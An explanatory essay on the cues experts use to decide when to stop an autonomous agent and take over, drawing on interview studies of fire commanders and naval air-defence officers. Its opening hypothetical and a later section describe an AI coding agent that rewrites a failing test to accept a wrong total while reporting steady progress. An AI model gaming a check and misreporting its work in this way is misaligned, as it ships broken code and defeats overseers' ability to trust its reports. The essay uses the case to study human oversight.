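# What cues experts use to decide when to take back control from an autonomous agent

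## The decision to take back control, and how experts' cues are studied

People who hand a task to a machine or another person can often stop the work and finish it themselves. Surgeons can take over from trainees, pilots from autopilots, and software developers from AI programs that write code. To do this well, they have to notice in time that the work is going wrong, often without an alarm. Since the 1980s, psychologists have interviewed firefighters, paramedics, tank platoon leaders and others about the signs they act on.

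In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an AI agent to fix sales tax code because an automated test keeps failing. The agent reads files, edits them and reruns the tests while the developer does other work, glancing over every few minutes. After twenty minutes, its messages describe steady progress. The developer checks the list of changed files, expecting to see only the tax module, but the test file is there too. She stops the run and discovers that the agent has rewritten the test to accept the wrong total. She restores the original test and fixes the code herself.

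The program in this story is an *agent*, a person or machine that has a task and chooses its own steps. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, in this case a file editor and a test runner. The developer is the *overseer*, the person who is responsible for the agent's work and can stop or replace it. A *takeover* happens when the overseer stops the agent and then does the work or redirects it. *Interruption* is a broader term for stopping an agent mid-task, whatever happens next. If the developer had paused the run, found a harmless change and let the agent continue, she would have interrupted it without taking over.

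A *cue* is something the overseer notices that changes her view of how the work is going. The name of the test file was a cue only because she had an expectancy, a prediction of what would happen next if all was well. Something missing can also be a cue, such as a log with no entry for a test run that the agent has just reported as passed.

The developer noticed that something was off when she saw the file name, decided to act a moment later, and worked out what was wrong only after that, when she read the edited test. These are three separate steps, and other overseers take them in a different order or get stuck between them. Someone can understand a fault and still let the agent run, because stopping would be disruptive or the agent may yet recover. Someone else can feel uneasy for an hour (psychologists call the onset of such concern "problem detection") and never look into it. An investigator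 who knows only that an overseer failed to step in cannot tell which of these happened, and the remedies differ. For example, a clearer display will not help a person who saw the fault but thought stopping would be too disruptive.

### When a takeover is worth its cost

For the decision to act, there is a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the agent will fail if the overseer leaves it alone. Let C be the cost of a needless takeover, or false alarm, and L the cost of a missed failure, over and above what a timely takeover would have cost. Leaving the agent alone then has an expected cost of pL. Taking over has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, since the overseer wastes C only in the cases where the agent would have succeeded. Takeover is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

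p > C/(C + L).

Suppose a needless takeover wastes one hour of the developer's time and a missed failure wastes nineteen. Then C = 1, L = 19, and the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Across twenty runs that each carry a 5% risk, she can expect to lose nineteen hours whether she takes over every time, with nineteen needless takeovers, or never takes over and misses the one expected failure. When the risk is just above the threshold, she is right to take over even though nearly all her takeovers will prove needless. An overseer whose takeovers all prove justified may well be waiting too long.

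The rule assumes that taking over always prevents the loss. If it succeeds in only a fraction r of cases, the expected loss it averts falls to rL and the threshold rises to C/(C + rL). With r at one half, the developer's threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. This adjustment matters for anyone who has not been following the agent's work. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) cites research on "out-of-the-loop" errors, in which a person who comes in to correct an AI after taking no part in the work may lack the awareness needed to finish the task. Such a person has less reason to step in, but only because their takeover is less likely to succeed.

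A short interruption lowers the threshold. If pausing for a quick look takes 15 minutes, and the look reliably shows whether the work is sound, pausing is worthwhile at any risk above about 1.3%.

Nobody does these calculations on the job. They are a small example of decision analysis, which Klein and MacGregor (1988) describe in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*. In decision analysis, a person lists the possible actions and their outcomes, gives each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total. The studies they cite found that analytical strategies like this did not work when people had less than a minute to respond, even on well-defined tasks. People are also poor judges of their own uncertainty. Experienced commanders in the field rarely report comparing options. They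 mostly recognise a situation as typical and take the first action that looks workable, which is called recognition-primed decision making.

The developer has more time than a fire commander because she can pause the agent, but the calculation is hardly easier for her. She has no figures on how often an edited test file accompanies a bad repair, and she would have to redo the calculation each time she looked. She uses the cue in place of the probability, and it can make her concerned enough to act without working out a number. Whether it raises her concern by the right amount depends partly on how rare failures are.

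### Finding out what experts notice

Skilled people use many cues that are not in any manual. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If fog still covered the tenth floor at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. A researcher who studied only the official procedures would never learn of this rule.

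Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide in their work. According to Militello's *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026), the term emerged in the late 1970s, as machines took over repetitive physical jobs and left people with the more complicated thinking. Older forms of task analysis recorded visible behaviour, so they revealed little about that thinking.

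The best established of these methods is the critical decision method (CDM), a type of interview. In *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) presented it as a variant of the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan published in 1954. They added probes, which are prepared questions about the cues and distinctions behind a judgment.

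An interview begins with the choice of a difficult incident. Klein and MacGregor explain that experts can say little about routine work because their skill has become automatic, and that in a wholly new situation they are novices like everyone else. The interviewers therefore looked for incidents that were out of the ordinary and that went well because someone experienced was there. They looked for recent ones, usually from the previous three months, and welcomed mistakes as well as successes.

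Next the interviewee tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. Fire commanders in the studies described everything from the moment the alarm came in. The researchers found that this approach made the interviewer a listener rather than an interrogator, and people became more cooperative.

The interviewer and interviewee then build a timeline of the incident. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, specifies that the timeline should include both physical events, such as an alarm going off, and what the person thought and perceived at the time. The form for the fire interviews also had a code for facts that the officer did not know when they occurred, with a note of when they came to light. This code is important in the developer's case because she stopped the agent before she discovered that it had rewritten the test,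 so the timeline should not list that discovery among the things she knew when she stopped it.

Once the timeline is settled, the interviewer goes back through it and stops at each decision, meaning each point where the person could have done something else. The interviewer asks what information the person used, where it came from and which alternatives were open, and finishes with "what if" questions about things that did not happen. A full interview with a fire officer took about two hours.

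In one incident account from the fire study, a dispatcher sent a fire chief to a tractor-trailer accident but gave the wrong location. The chief saw a column of black smoke elsewhere and drove towards it. He found an overturned tanker full of jet fuel, burning and split along its length. He felt relieved, because a tanker broken in half would have been more likely to explode. When the fire was nearly under control, a storm sewer behind him burst into flame. He realised that burning fuel had got into the sewers and that he could not manage both problems, so he called for another alarm and gave the sewers to the next chief who arrived.

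The chief was not taking over from an agent, but the account has the detail that a study of takeovers needs, because it links each cue to what it meant to him and what he did about it. He gave more weight to the smoke than to a report, and the shape of the split made him less worried. Klein and MacGregor sort such moments into elaborations, where new information makes the existing goals more specific, and shifts, where the person drops those goals and adopts new ones. The developer's takeover was a shift, because she stopped waiting for a repair and acted to protect the test instead.

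Researchers can use a set of these interviews to compile a critical cue inventory, which Klein's *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (2020) defines as a collection of all the cues identified in the interviews. One inventory, compiled from interviews with paramedics, lists cues for recognising heart attack victims, including cues that appear before the standard symptoms. It became the basis of a training video.

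### The questions, put to someone who stopped an AI agent

The method transfers fairly easily to software work. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes its use with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems, and *Understanding factors that influence unintentional insider threat* (2021) reports its use with people who had been through a cyber breach and were not security experts. The questions below adapt probes from Klein and MacGregor and from Hoffman for developers.

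| Probe | Question to the developer | What the answer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | What did you see, or fail to see, just before you stopped the agent? | The candidate cue |
| Source | Did that come from the file list, the log or the agent's own messages? How confident were you in it? | The evidence she trusted |
| Expectancy | At that point, what did you think the agent would do next? | The prediction that failed |
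| Conflict | Did the agent's report point one way and your own judgment another? | How she weighed the agent's account |
| Options | What else could you have done? Did you consider it at the time? | Whether she compared alternatives |
| Earlier case | Did this remind you of another run? What was different? | The experience behind the judgment |
| Novice | What might a new colleague have made of the same screen? | The part that takes skill |
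| What if | If the test file had not been on the list, when would you next have looked? | How much depended on one cue |
| Missing data | What information would have let you decide sooner? | Gaps in the display |

None of these questions begins with "why". Klein and MacGregor warn that "why" questions encourage people to give elaborate reasoning that bears little relation to what they actually thought. But their own interview guide asks which rule the officer was following, which seems to invite much the same kind of elaboration.

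Such studies are usually small. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* (2022) draws on interviews with ten people, each with at least ten years' experience, and notes that five or six experts are usually enough to reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add little new information. Analysts then sort the statements into categories. Hoffman gives 85% agreement between independent coders as the usual standard. Agreement at that level shows that the categories are clear, but not that the interviewees remembered correctly.

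### How far to believe the answers

An obvious concern with these interviews is how well people remember the incidents. Klein and MacGregor thought that people recalled critical incidents well even after a year, because the incidents were vivid and people had gone over and discussed them in the meantime. Militello cites a study by Taynor and colleagues (1987) in which interviewees reported their incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. This is evidence that the accounts are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because repeated telling may itself make a story stable.

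Hindsight adds to the problem, because the developer now knows that the agent had tampered with the test and can easily remember a faint doubt as "I knew at once". Coding the facts that she learned later will show where she has placed one too early in her account, but not whether she remembers a feeling as stronger than it was.

She may also have made up her reasons afterwards without realizing it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often report more about their own mental processes than they can know. Klein and MacGregor concede that critical cues were particularly hard to obtain for decisions people made by recognition, and easier to obtain when people had time to deliberate. This is a problem for the study of takeovers, because interviews reveal least about the decisions we would most like to explain, those in which an expert quickly spots a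 problem.

The choice of incidents is the most serious problem for anyone trying to identify reliable warning signs, because interviewees pick dramatic cases. The developer will not nominate the thirty runs in which a test file appeared on the list for a good reason, and she cannot nominate failures she never noticed. Even a large collection of interviews therefore leaves open how often a cue is a false alarm and how many failures occur without it.

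Some evidence supports CDM interviews. Militello describes work in which an independent group of nurses judged the findings of CDM interviews with nurses to be accurate, useful and specific. The findings also included expertise that the existing training materials had left out. So the interviews capture something that colleagues recognise, although colleagues can share a mistaken belief.

Practitioners treat the reports as sources of hypotheses, which is a good answer to most of these objections as long as someone then tests the hypotheses. For example, other people can check the claim that "developers stop an agent when it touches a file they did not expect", but they might never have thought to check it without the interview.

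Records made at the time are the easiest place to start. The fire researchers compared their timelines with official incident reports where they could. An overseer of an AI agent may have a much better record, a log with the time of every step. An investigator can use it to check whether the file name was on the screen before the developer stopped the run. Searching other logs for runs where the same name appeared and the overseer did nothing also starts to correct the bias towards dramatic cases.

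In a simulation, every participant faces the same incident. Militello describes a simulation interview in which people work through a prepared scenario, which can be as simple as a written text, and then answer CDM-style questions about each major event. Because the researcher wrote the scenario, he or she knows what happened and which cues were present. The drawback is that participants know it is an exercise.

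Experiments can go further by varying the cues. Klein and MacGregor suggest using the lens model to corroborate interviews. The researcher shows an overseer many cases in which the cues differ, records a judgment on each, and fits an equation that predicts the judgment from a weighted sum of the cues. If the developer says that unexpected files matter most to her but their weight comes out near zero, that is evidence against her account. A large weight supports her account but doesn't prove it, because an equation can predict a person's judgments well without describing how the person reached them. A more direct test would replay a recorded run to two groups of overseers, with the test file on the list for only one group, and compare how many in each group stop the agent, and when.

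## Fire commanders: noticing that a familiar situation has changed

In 1985 the US Army wanted to know how experienced people make decisions when they have very little time and lives are at stake, so it paid a small research company to interview city fire officers. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers, using an early form of the critical decision method. They had 12 to 37 years' experience, with a mean of 23, and most were chiefs. They described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

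At 127 of the 156 decision points in the incidents, over 80%, the commanders recognised the situation as typical and went straight to the action that usually goes with it. They compared options at only 18, fewer than 12%, and had to invent something at the other 11. The researchers had expected commanders under pressure to narrow the choice to two options and compare those, and had thought even that was a radical idea. The commanders made 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

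Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one week-long fire at an oil pumping station. The local firefighters had never seen a fire like it and argued for days about what to do. In the other incidents, officers compared options at 10 of 134 points, or about 7%.

### What counted as a decision

The officers rarely thought they had decided anything, even when they could have acted differently. The interviewers had to look for alternatives, sometimes by asking what a foolish novice might have tried or by suggesting an option themselves. They counted a decision point wherever they could find two possible actions. Klein and colleagues call this part of the analysis "largely inferential", and they also inferred most of their ratings of time pressure. Coding one incident took between three and seven hours. Colleagues read and criticised each analysis, but the researchers never tested whether two people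 coding the same interview separately would agree.

This affects the headline figures because whenever the researchers supplied an alternative the officer had never thought of, they added a decision point at which the officer could not have compared options. A stricter definition would have produced fewer decision points and a larger share of comparisons. However, the interviewers asked first about rules and deliberation, and turned to other explanations only when the officers said they had not worked that way. The incidents were also hard ones, where deliberation should have been most likely.

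A second fireground study supports the general finding. Calderwood, Crandall and Klein (1987) found that less experienced commanders deliberated more over options and relied less on recognition than experienced ones, according to the summary in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990). The study came from the same research group, so it is not a fully independent check. Neither result shows that recognition leads to good decisions. The 1988 study examined how officers decided, regardless of whether they were right, and some had made mistakes.

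### The recognition-primed decision model

The researchers built the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model to explain how someone can find a workable action without comparing it with others. The model starts with a prototype, a general picture of a kind of situation that forms as many similar experiences merge in memory. An officer who has been to hundreds of house fires recognizes a new one as a house fire and rarely thinks of a particular past fire.

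*Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes how an officer who recognises a situation knows which cues are relevant, what to expect next, which goals are plausible and which actions are typical. At an ordinary house fire, the relevant cues include the colour of the smoke. The officer expects the smoke to whiten soon after water reaches the place where the fire is mainly burning, because the water turns to steam. Saving the house is a plausible goal. The typical action is to take a hose in through the front, since spraying from the back would drive the fire further into the house.

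In the simplest version of the model, the officer recognises the situation and acts. There are two more complicated versions.

When an officer doubts an action, he runs a mental simulation, imagining step by step how it would go. He then carries out the action, changes it, or drops it and tries the next idea. A rescue lieutenant did this when a semi-conscious woman was lying face down across the supports of a road sign above a motorway. He imagined attaching the usual harness, which fastens at the front, and saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second device for the same reason and could not find a simple way to adapt it. He then thought of a ladder belt, which fastens from behind, and ordered it. All this took less than a minute. But his simulation missed a problem with the belt. It was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped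 through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below.

The other version applies when the situation stops making sense. The officer tries to build a story that explains the evidence, and if new evidence does not fit, he looks for a different story. A takeover enters the model here, because events can contradict an expectancy while the work is still going on. If water goes on the fire and the smoke stays black, the officer has reason to doubt that he recognized the fire correctly, and therefore to doubt the action he chose based on that recognition.

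There is much less evidence for this part of the model than for the rest. Klein and colleagues found only three decision points where a mismatch with the prototype made an officer change plans. Their original diagram shows recognition producing expectations, but not what happens when those expectations turn out to be wrong. Klein's 1995 version includes diagnosis as a separate level. Officers often changed their understanding of the situation, usually three to five times in an incident, but many of those changes followed events anyone would have noticed, such as an explosion.

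### The cues on the checklist

While coding the interviews, the researchers drew up a checklist of nine factors that commanders take into account. The table below merges the two that concern danger to people and adds an example from the incidents to each row.

| Group | What the commander considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fire | Colour, amount and toxicity of smoke; amount and location of flame; chemicals; risk of explosion; rate of change | Bright orange flame at a window meant a very hot fire with plenty of air |
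| The building | Type, materials, special features, age | A factory had polyurethane insulation, which gives off highly toxic smoke, so the chief kept crews outside |
| The fire in the building | Where its seat is and where it can spread | A clothes chute carried flames from a basement to the fourth floor |
| The weather | Temperature, moisture, wind | Burning debris flew towards houses near a lumberyard on a windy night |
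| People in danger | Signs of victims, likely occupants, elderly or disabled residents, risk to the crew | A roof that felt spongy meant that fire was probably burning directly beneath the crew |
| The attack | Progress and hindrances | Smoke that had not whitened after half a minute meant that the water was missing the seat of the fire |
| Resources | What is available, what is needed, special needs | Bells on the air tanks meant that the crew needed new ones |
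| Goals | Rescue, controlling the fire, saving property | Flames on the top floor made a captain put rescue ahead of firefighting |

The row about the attack is the most useful for deciding when to take over, because it concerns whether the current plan is working. In the white smoke example, the commander knows what should change, in which direction and how soon, so he can tell when the change has failed to happen. A manual's instruction to make sure the water is hitting the seat of the fire includes none of these details.

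Some of these cues are hard to teach. The captain checked the spongy roof because all roofs can feel spongy to an inexperienced firefighter. The person who notices a cue is also often not the person who can act on it. The captain ordered everyone off that section and radioed the chief, who replied only that he had understood. The two men had rarely worked together, and the captain suspected that the chief had not grasped how bad the situation was, so he climbed down and repeated the report face to face. The chief called for more crews only after that, when smoke was also visible behind the building.

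*Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* extends the list with interviews with 15 firefighters in the UK and 15 in Nigeria. It identifies 41 cues at 134 decision points and sorts them into five types: cues about safety, the nature of the problem, the surroundings, people's emotions, and who should be in command. One safety cue is smoke that pours out of an open door and is then suddenly sucked back in. This means the fire is short of oxygen and may explode, so the crew should pull the door shut. The emotional cues include a crowd's shouts for help, although one officer warned that crowds can make a small fire seem serious.

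The cues about command are the closest to takeovers, because senior officers use them to decide when to replace a junior officer. Some are fixed rules. One British district commander said he was obliged to take over once five fire engines were at the scene. That rule is easy to apply but doesn't take into account how well the junior officer is doing. Other cues depend on judgment. An area commander arrived at a house fire, saw firefighters taking a hose down an alley to attack from the back, and stopped them before he had found the officer in charge. He was reacting to a specific action he thought was wrong, which required him to know more about fires than the people he was overruling.

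### The house fire

*Sources of power* (Klein, 1998) describes the best-known case from this research. A lieutenant led a hose crew into a one-storey house with a fire in the kitchen at the back. They sprayed water on the fire, but it roared back. They tried again with the same result and retreated a few steps. The lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong and ordered everyone out of the house. As soon as they had left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about.

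The fire did not match three of his expectations. Water should have had more effect on a kitchen fire. The living room was hotter than a small fire in another room would have made it. A fire that hot should also have been noisy, but the house was very quiet. The main fire was in the basement, so the water was not reaching it, the heat was rising from below, and the floor was muffling the sound.

At first the lieutenant put his decision down to a sixth sense. Under close questioning he could name the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect, but at the time he could not have said what they meant or what was happening if it was not a kitchen fire. He acted because he realised he did not understand the situation. Klein suggests that he found his reasons hard to describe partly because he was reacting to things that were *not* happening.

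The rule from the previous section, p > C/(C + L), shows why it can be sensible to abandon a plan without knowing what is wrong with it. Staying could have killed the crew, whereas leaving needlessly would have meant losing a few minutes and perhaps more of the kitchen. If the deaths would be a thousand times as bad as the delay and damage, the lieutenant should leave whenever the risk is above about 0.1%. He can hardly be confident that the risk is lower than that when his explanation of the fire has just failed, and he can work out the cause from the street.

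The story has changed somewhat as it has been retold. The 1988 study describes what is evidently the same fire, but there the officer is a captain in charge of only the first floor, and the house has two and a half storeys. The withdrawal is also much messier. The captain had sent one man outside to rest without telling the others, so they shouted on their way out that he was missing. The captain stayed behind to ask about him and had to jump out of a window when the floor of the next room collapsed.

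All three failed expectancies appear in both versions, which is reassuring. But the captain gave his interview ten years after the fire, when he had long known about the basement, so he may have best remembered the signs that a basement fire would explain. His evidence about the heat is the most convincing because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open and could feel the heat without knowing about the basement.

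Another officer in the study also credited a sixth sense, though his warning signs were easier to identify. He took a crew into a dark dance hall to fight a fire he knew was in the basement. The wooden floor was warm, the air was getting hotter and they could hear the fire crackling beneath them. After 15 to 20 minutes he had a strange feeling of being alone and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed two or three minutes later. He was right about where the fire was, and the danger grew until he acted on it. A novice could have learned a rule about warm wooden floors above a basement fire, but a rule for the house fire would be much harder to write because heat and quiet were alarming only in combination.

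### When commanders notice late or act late

A commander does not always change his mind when an expectation fails. One captain found a fire in the basement of an apartment building, with flames rising up a clothes chute. He assumed that it had only just started and planned to stop it at the second floor. His crew took the first hose to the first floor and reported that the fire had already passed it. He sent a second hose to the second floor and a third to the third floor, and got the same report each time. He gave up on stopping the fire and concentrated on getting people out only after he walked round to the front and saw flames along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing.

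Each report had contradicted his prediction, but he could deal with each one by moving the same plan up a floor. Klein describes a similar pattern in his 1995 talk. He searched a collection of decisions for ones that people judged to be poor, and found 25. The most common reason by far was lack of experience, followed by lack of timely information. In the remaining group, the person had all the information needed but explained away each clue and kept the mistaken belief. For an overseer, this suggests counting the surprises they have explained away, since three small surprises that each have an innocent explanation may together be good evidence that the original reading was wrong.

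Worry about the consequences of a false alarm can also delay action after someone has noticed the danger. At a gas leak in a city centre, the captain was torn between planning for the best case and planning for the worst. One house near the leak was empty and locked, and he sent people to look for a key because he disliked the popular image of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". The crew eventually forced their way in. The house later exploded. Looking back, the captain thought he had been reluctant to accept how serious the leak was and should have broken in earlier.

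A commander who takes over the work himself can lose track of the rest of the operation. At a house fire with two children inside, a chief put on a mask, took the only two masked firefighters and went to the bedroom window. They found both children, who did not survive. Meanwhile, nobody had fully surveyed the building, and crews took about an hour to find the source of the fire. Klein and colleagues note that communications and equipment placement suffered for lack of supervision outside. Likewise, a person who takes over one agent's work can find it harder to oversee the others.

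### Wildland crews and the decision to retreat

Crews fighting forest and grass fires may also need a long time to get away, so the cue to leave has to come while the danger still looks distant. They plan an escape route to a safety zone, where they can survive if the fire overruns the area.

Suppose a fire is 1,500 metres from a crew's escape route and moving towards it at 50 metres a minute, so it will arrive in 30 minutes. If the crew needs 20 minutes to reach the safety zone, it seems to have 10 minutes to spare. But if the wind rises and the fire doubles its speed, it will arrive in 15 minutes, before the crew can reach the safety zone. To be safe against that wind, the crew would have to start walking when the fire was 2,000 metres away (100 metres a minute for 20 minutes), before anything alarming had happened.

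Some crews therefore agree on the signal beforehand. Fire Engineering's *Tactical Decision Points* recommends objective triggers based on the fire, the operation or the time. Everyone should know them, and nobody should have to debate whether one has occurred. Fryer, Dennison and Cova suggest a computer model of evacuation as another possible aid. They note that firefighters relying on judgment alone may lack experience or knowledge of the terrain, have stretched their resources too far, or have lost track of the situation.

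A commander can also set a private time limit, such as deciding to leave if the fire is still burning at two o'clock. The limit applies even when the commander is busy or the work seems to be going well. It takes no skill in noticing cues, and it still works when there are none. But it ignores the crew's actual progress, so it will sometimes stop a crew that was about to succeed.

A chief in the city study used a rule of this kind while his crew waited below a burning attic. He could hear the roof giving way and feel bits of plaster falling, but he said his main reason for wanting to leave was that they had been inside too long. He expected some part of the structure to fail after 15 to 20 minutes of fire. He ordered a lieutenant down from the attic, but the lieutenant shouted back that he had a good spot. That one confident answer was enough for the chief to waive his time limit and let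 him stay if he went no further. Just then something fell, and the lieutenant's helmet came flying down the stairs. The chief and two others climbed the remains of the staircase to rescue him and found him unhurt. The roof collapsed soon after everyone had left.

Wildland commanders have similar trouble stopping. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, Barton and Sutcliffe (2009) found that officers often saw the signs that a plan was failing. Fires got out of control mainly because the officers were too absorbed in events to pause and use those signs to update their understanding of the situation. Barton and Sutcliffe call this "dysfunctional momentum". If they are right, giving such officers more cues would do little good, but a timer that forces them to pause might help.

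Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) developed a description of how people detect problems, using 52 incidents from earlier studies and extra interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons. In a longer account, *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) argue that cues to a problem are often subtle and depend on context, and that what counts as a discrepancy depends on a person's experience and on how they already see the situation. They reject an older theory that people become concerned once discrepancies accumulate to a threshold. The captain with the clothes chute, for example, had three reports that the fire was higher than he expected, but as long as he believed that it had only just started, he used them to decide where to send the next hose.

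Noticing a change is even harder from a distance. Taynor and colleagues observed 17 senior commanders running the response to a large forest fire. At command posts, they could seldom rely on their own senses as a city officer can, and depended heavily on other people's reports. They still used recognition at most of the 110 decision points studied, especially for firefighting itself. For organisational matters, such as negotiating over resources, they mostly compared options. So expert recognition can work from a distance, at least when experienced people send the reports. The study does not show how well it would work with unreliable reports.

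### Where the comparison with fire breaks down

A fire has no intentions and doesn't report on itself. Commanders can rely on white smoke without making it a less reliable sign, because water turns to steam whether or not anyone is watching. An AI agent, however, can make a task look successful when it isn't. The agent in the opening example was asked to make a test pass, and it changed the test, so the developer could no longer rely on a passing test the way firefighters rely on white smoke.

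The firefighters in these studies also had to judge reports from colleagues, who were usually honest but sometimes wrong. At one fire, a trusted firefighter checked the upper floor of a house and reported that it was clear, and minutes later flames burned through the roof. At another, in an eight-storey building, a lieutenant came up from the basement and told two chiefs that he thought the fire was out. Seconds later, one of the chiefs looked up and saw smoke puffing from the top of the lift shaft. He could check the lieutenant's report by looking at the building, whereas a developer who reads only an agent's progress messages has to open the files to do the same.

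## Naval air-defence officers: judging the intent behind a radar track

An air-defence officer on a warship works in the combat information centre, where an approaching aircraft appears as a symbol on a screen with a course, speed and height. The officer can't check a report by looking at the aircraft, as a fire chief can by looking at a building. The aircraft may be an attacker, an airliner or a friendly jet with its transponder off. No instrument measures what the pilot intends, so the officer has to judge it.

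Like an overseer, these officers watch something with its own purpose from outside and must decide whether to stop it. But their false alarms do far more harm than a fire commander's, because firing needlessly kills everyone in the aircraft. If an officer considers those deaths as bad as losing the ship, C equals L in the rule p > C/(C + L), and firing is justified only when an attack is more likely than not. Vague unease, which should be enough for a fire commander to order a hose crew out of a building, falls well short of that threshold.

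In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter. According to *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008), the US Navy became interested in how experienced people make decisions in the field after this incident. *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) reports a study of anti-air warfare officers on cruisers with Aegis, the radar and missile system that the Vincennes carried. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) is apparently an earlier report on the same work. The researchers interviewed 31 people about 14 incidents and identified 183 decisions. In 103 of these (56%), the officers were working out what was going on.

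Officers judged the intent behind a track in two main ways. In 87% of cases they matched features, comparing what they saw with patterns they knew. For example, they might take a contact to be an airliner if it was at 30,000 feet on a civil air route and moving at an airliner's speed. In 12% of cases they built a story, a new explanation of how the events fitted together. An officer might do this when an aircraft leaves a military airfield, circles, and then turns towards the ship, because no single pattern covers all three actions.

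If those percentages refer to the 103 judgements, the officers built about a dozen stories in 14 incidents, nearly one per incident. Story building made up a small share of the judgements, but it may have come up in most of the incidents that officers found hard. Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, argues that experienced people generally find it harder to assess a situation than to choose an action.

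### A missile that only one report mentioned

During the 1991 Gulf War, an officer received a report that someone had launched an Exocet, a French-made anti-ship missile. The officer doubted it because no other ship was reporting a launch. The cue came from the radio rather than a screen, since the radio was quiet when it should have been busy if the report was true.

How strongly such a silence counts against a launch depends on how likely the other ships were to report a real one. Suppose three ships each have a 70% chance of noticing a real launch and reporting it in time. If they work independently, all three will fail to report it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). An officer who began by thinking a launch as likely as not should now put its probability at under 3%. But if all three ships depend on the same radar picture, they will succeed or fail together. The chance of silence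 after a real launch is then 30%, and the officer should still put the probability of a launch at about 23%, which is too high to ignore.

The silence from other ships also has to last long enough, and their crews must be willing to speak. An Exocet covers a kilometre in roughly three seconds, so a real missile would come some 20 kilometres closer while an officer waited a minute for other ships to report it. A crew that sees nothing unusual but assumes that somebody else has a better view will stay quiet whether or not there is a missile.

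### HMS Gloucester: certainty before reasons

On 25 February 1991, allied ships were within ten miles of the Kuwaiti coast when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester detected a fast contact leaving the shore 21 miles away. According to the official despatch in The Gazette, the British government's journal of record, the operations room team identified it as a Silkworm anti-ship missile in less than a minute. The ship fired two missiles and destroyed it.

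In *Sources of power*, Klein describes the incident from the point of view of the officer in charge of air defence. Almost as soon as he saw the contact, he was convinced it was a missile, but he could not say why. American attack aircraft had been returning over the same coast. They looked much like a Silkworm missile on his screen, flew at similar speeds, and did not always have their transponders on. A Silkworm flew lower, but his main radar did not show height. He thought the contact had accelerated as it left the coast, but people who later studied the recordings could find no acceleration.

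Klein attributes the officer's reaction to where the contact first appeared. The radar could not pick out objects against the land, and it lost low-flying objects for longer than high ones. A low-flying missile would therefore first appear further out to sea than the returning aircraft did. Someone used to seeing aircraft appear close to the shore might feel that the contact had covered the distance too quickly, and experience that as acceleration.

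This account is ingenious and would explain why the officer believed he had seen something that the recordings did not contain, but it is speculative. The officer did not mention where the contact appeared. The researchers worked it out afterwards, when they knew the contact was a missile and were looking for a difference he could have noticed. A simpler possibility is that he was expecting an attack, would have been alarmed by any fast contact from that coast, and happened to be right. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how often returning aircraft had given him the same feeling. An experiment could also replay tracks to experienced officers and vary only where the contact first appears.

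### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. It had left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and the Iranian air force. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

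Investigators had an unusually good record of those seven minutes. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes of the ship's radar data and of the buttons that most of the console operators pressed. The tapes could not show what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their own displays.

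| | What the crew reported or recalled | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A Mode II code, which Iranian F-14 fighters used | Only Mode III, which airliners and military aircraft both use |
| Height | Falling, and about 7,800 feet around the time of launch | Rising throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch and 13,500 at impact |
| Speed | About 445 knots and increasing | 385 knots at launch, after a gradual rise |
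| Path | Veering into an attack position | Inside its 20-mile-wide air route, about 3.4 miles from the centre line |

The idea that the aircraft was an F-14 came from a single transponder reading. An operator had pointed his equipment at Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the operator had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions that day.

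The operator announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice network. Several people also believed they had heard the ship's signals intelligence team report one, so a second source seemed to confirm the reading. The team's operator denied making the report, although Fogarty thought the team probably had raised the first alert. The tactical information coordinator interrogated the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but in the same minute he reported it to other ships as an F-14.

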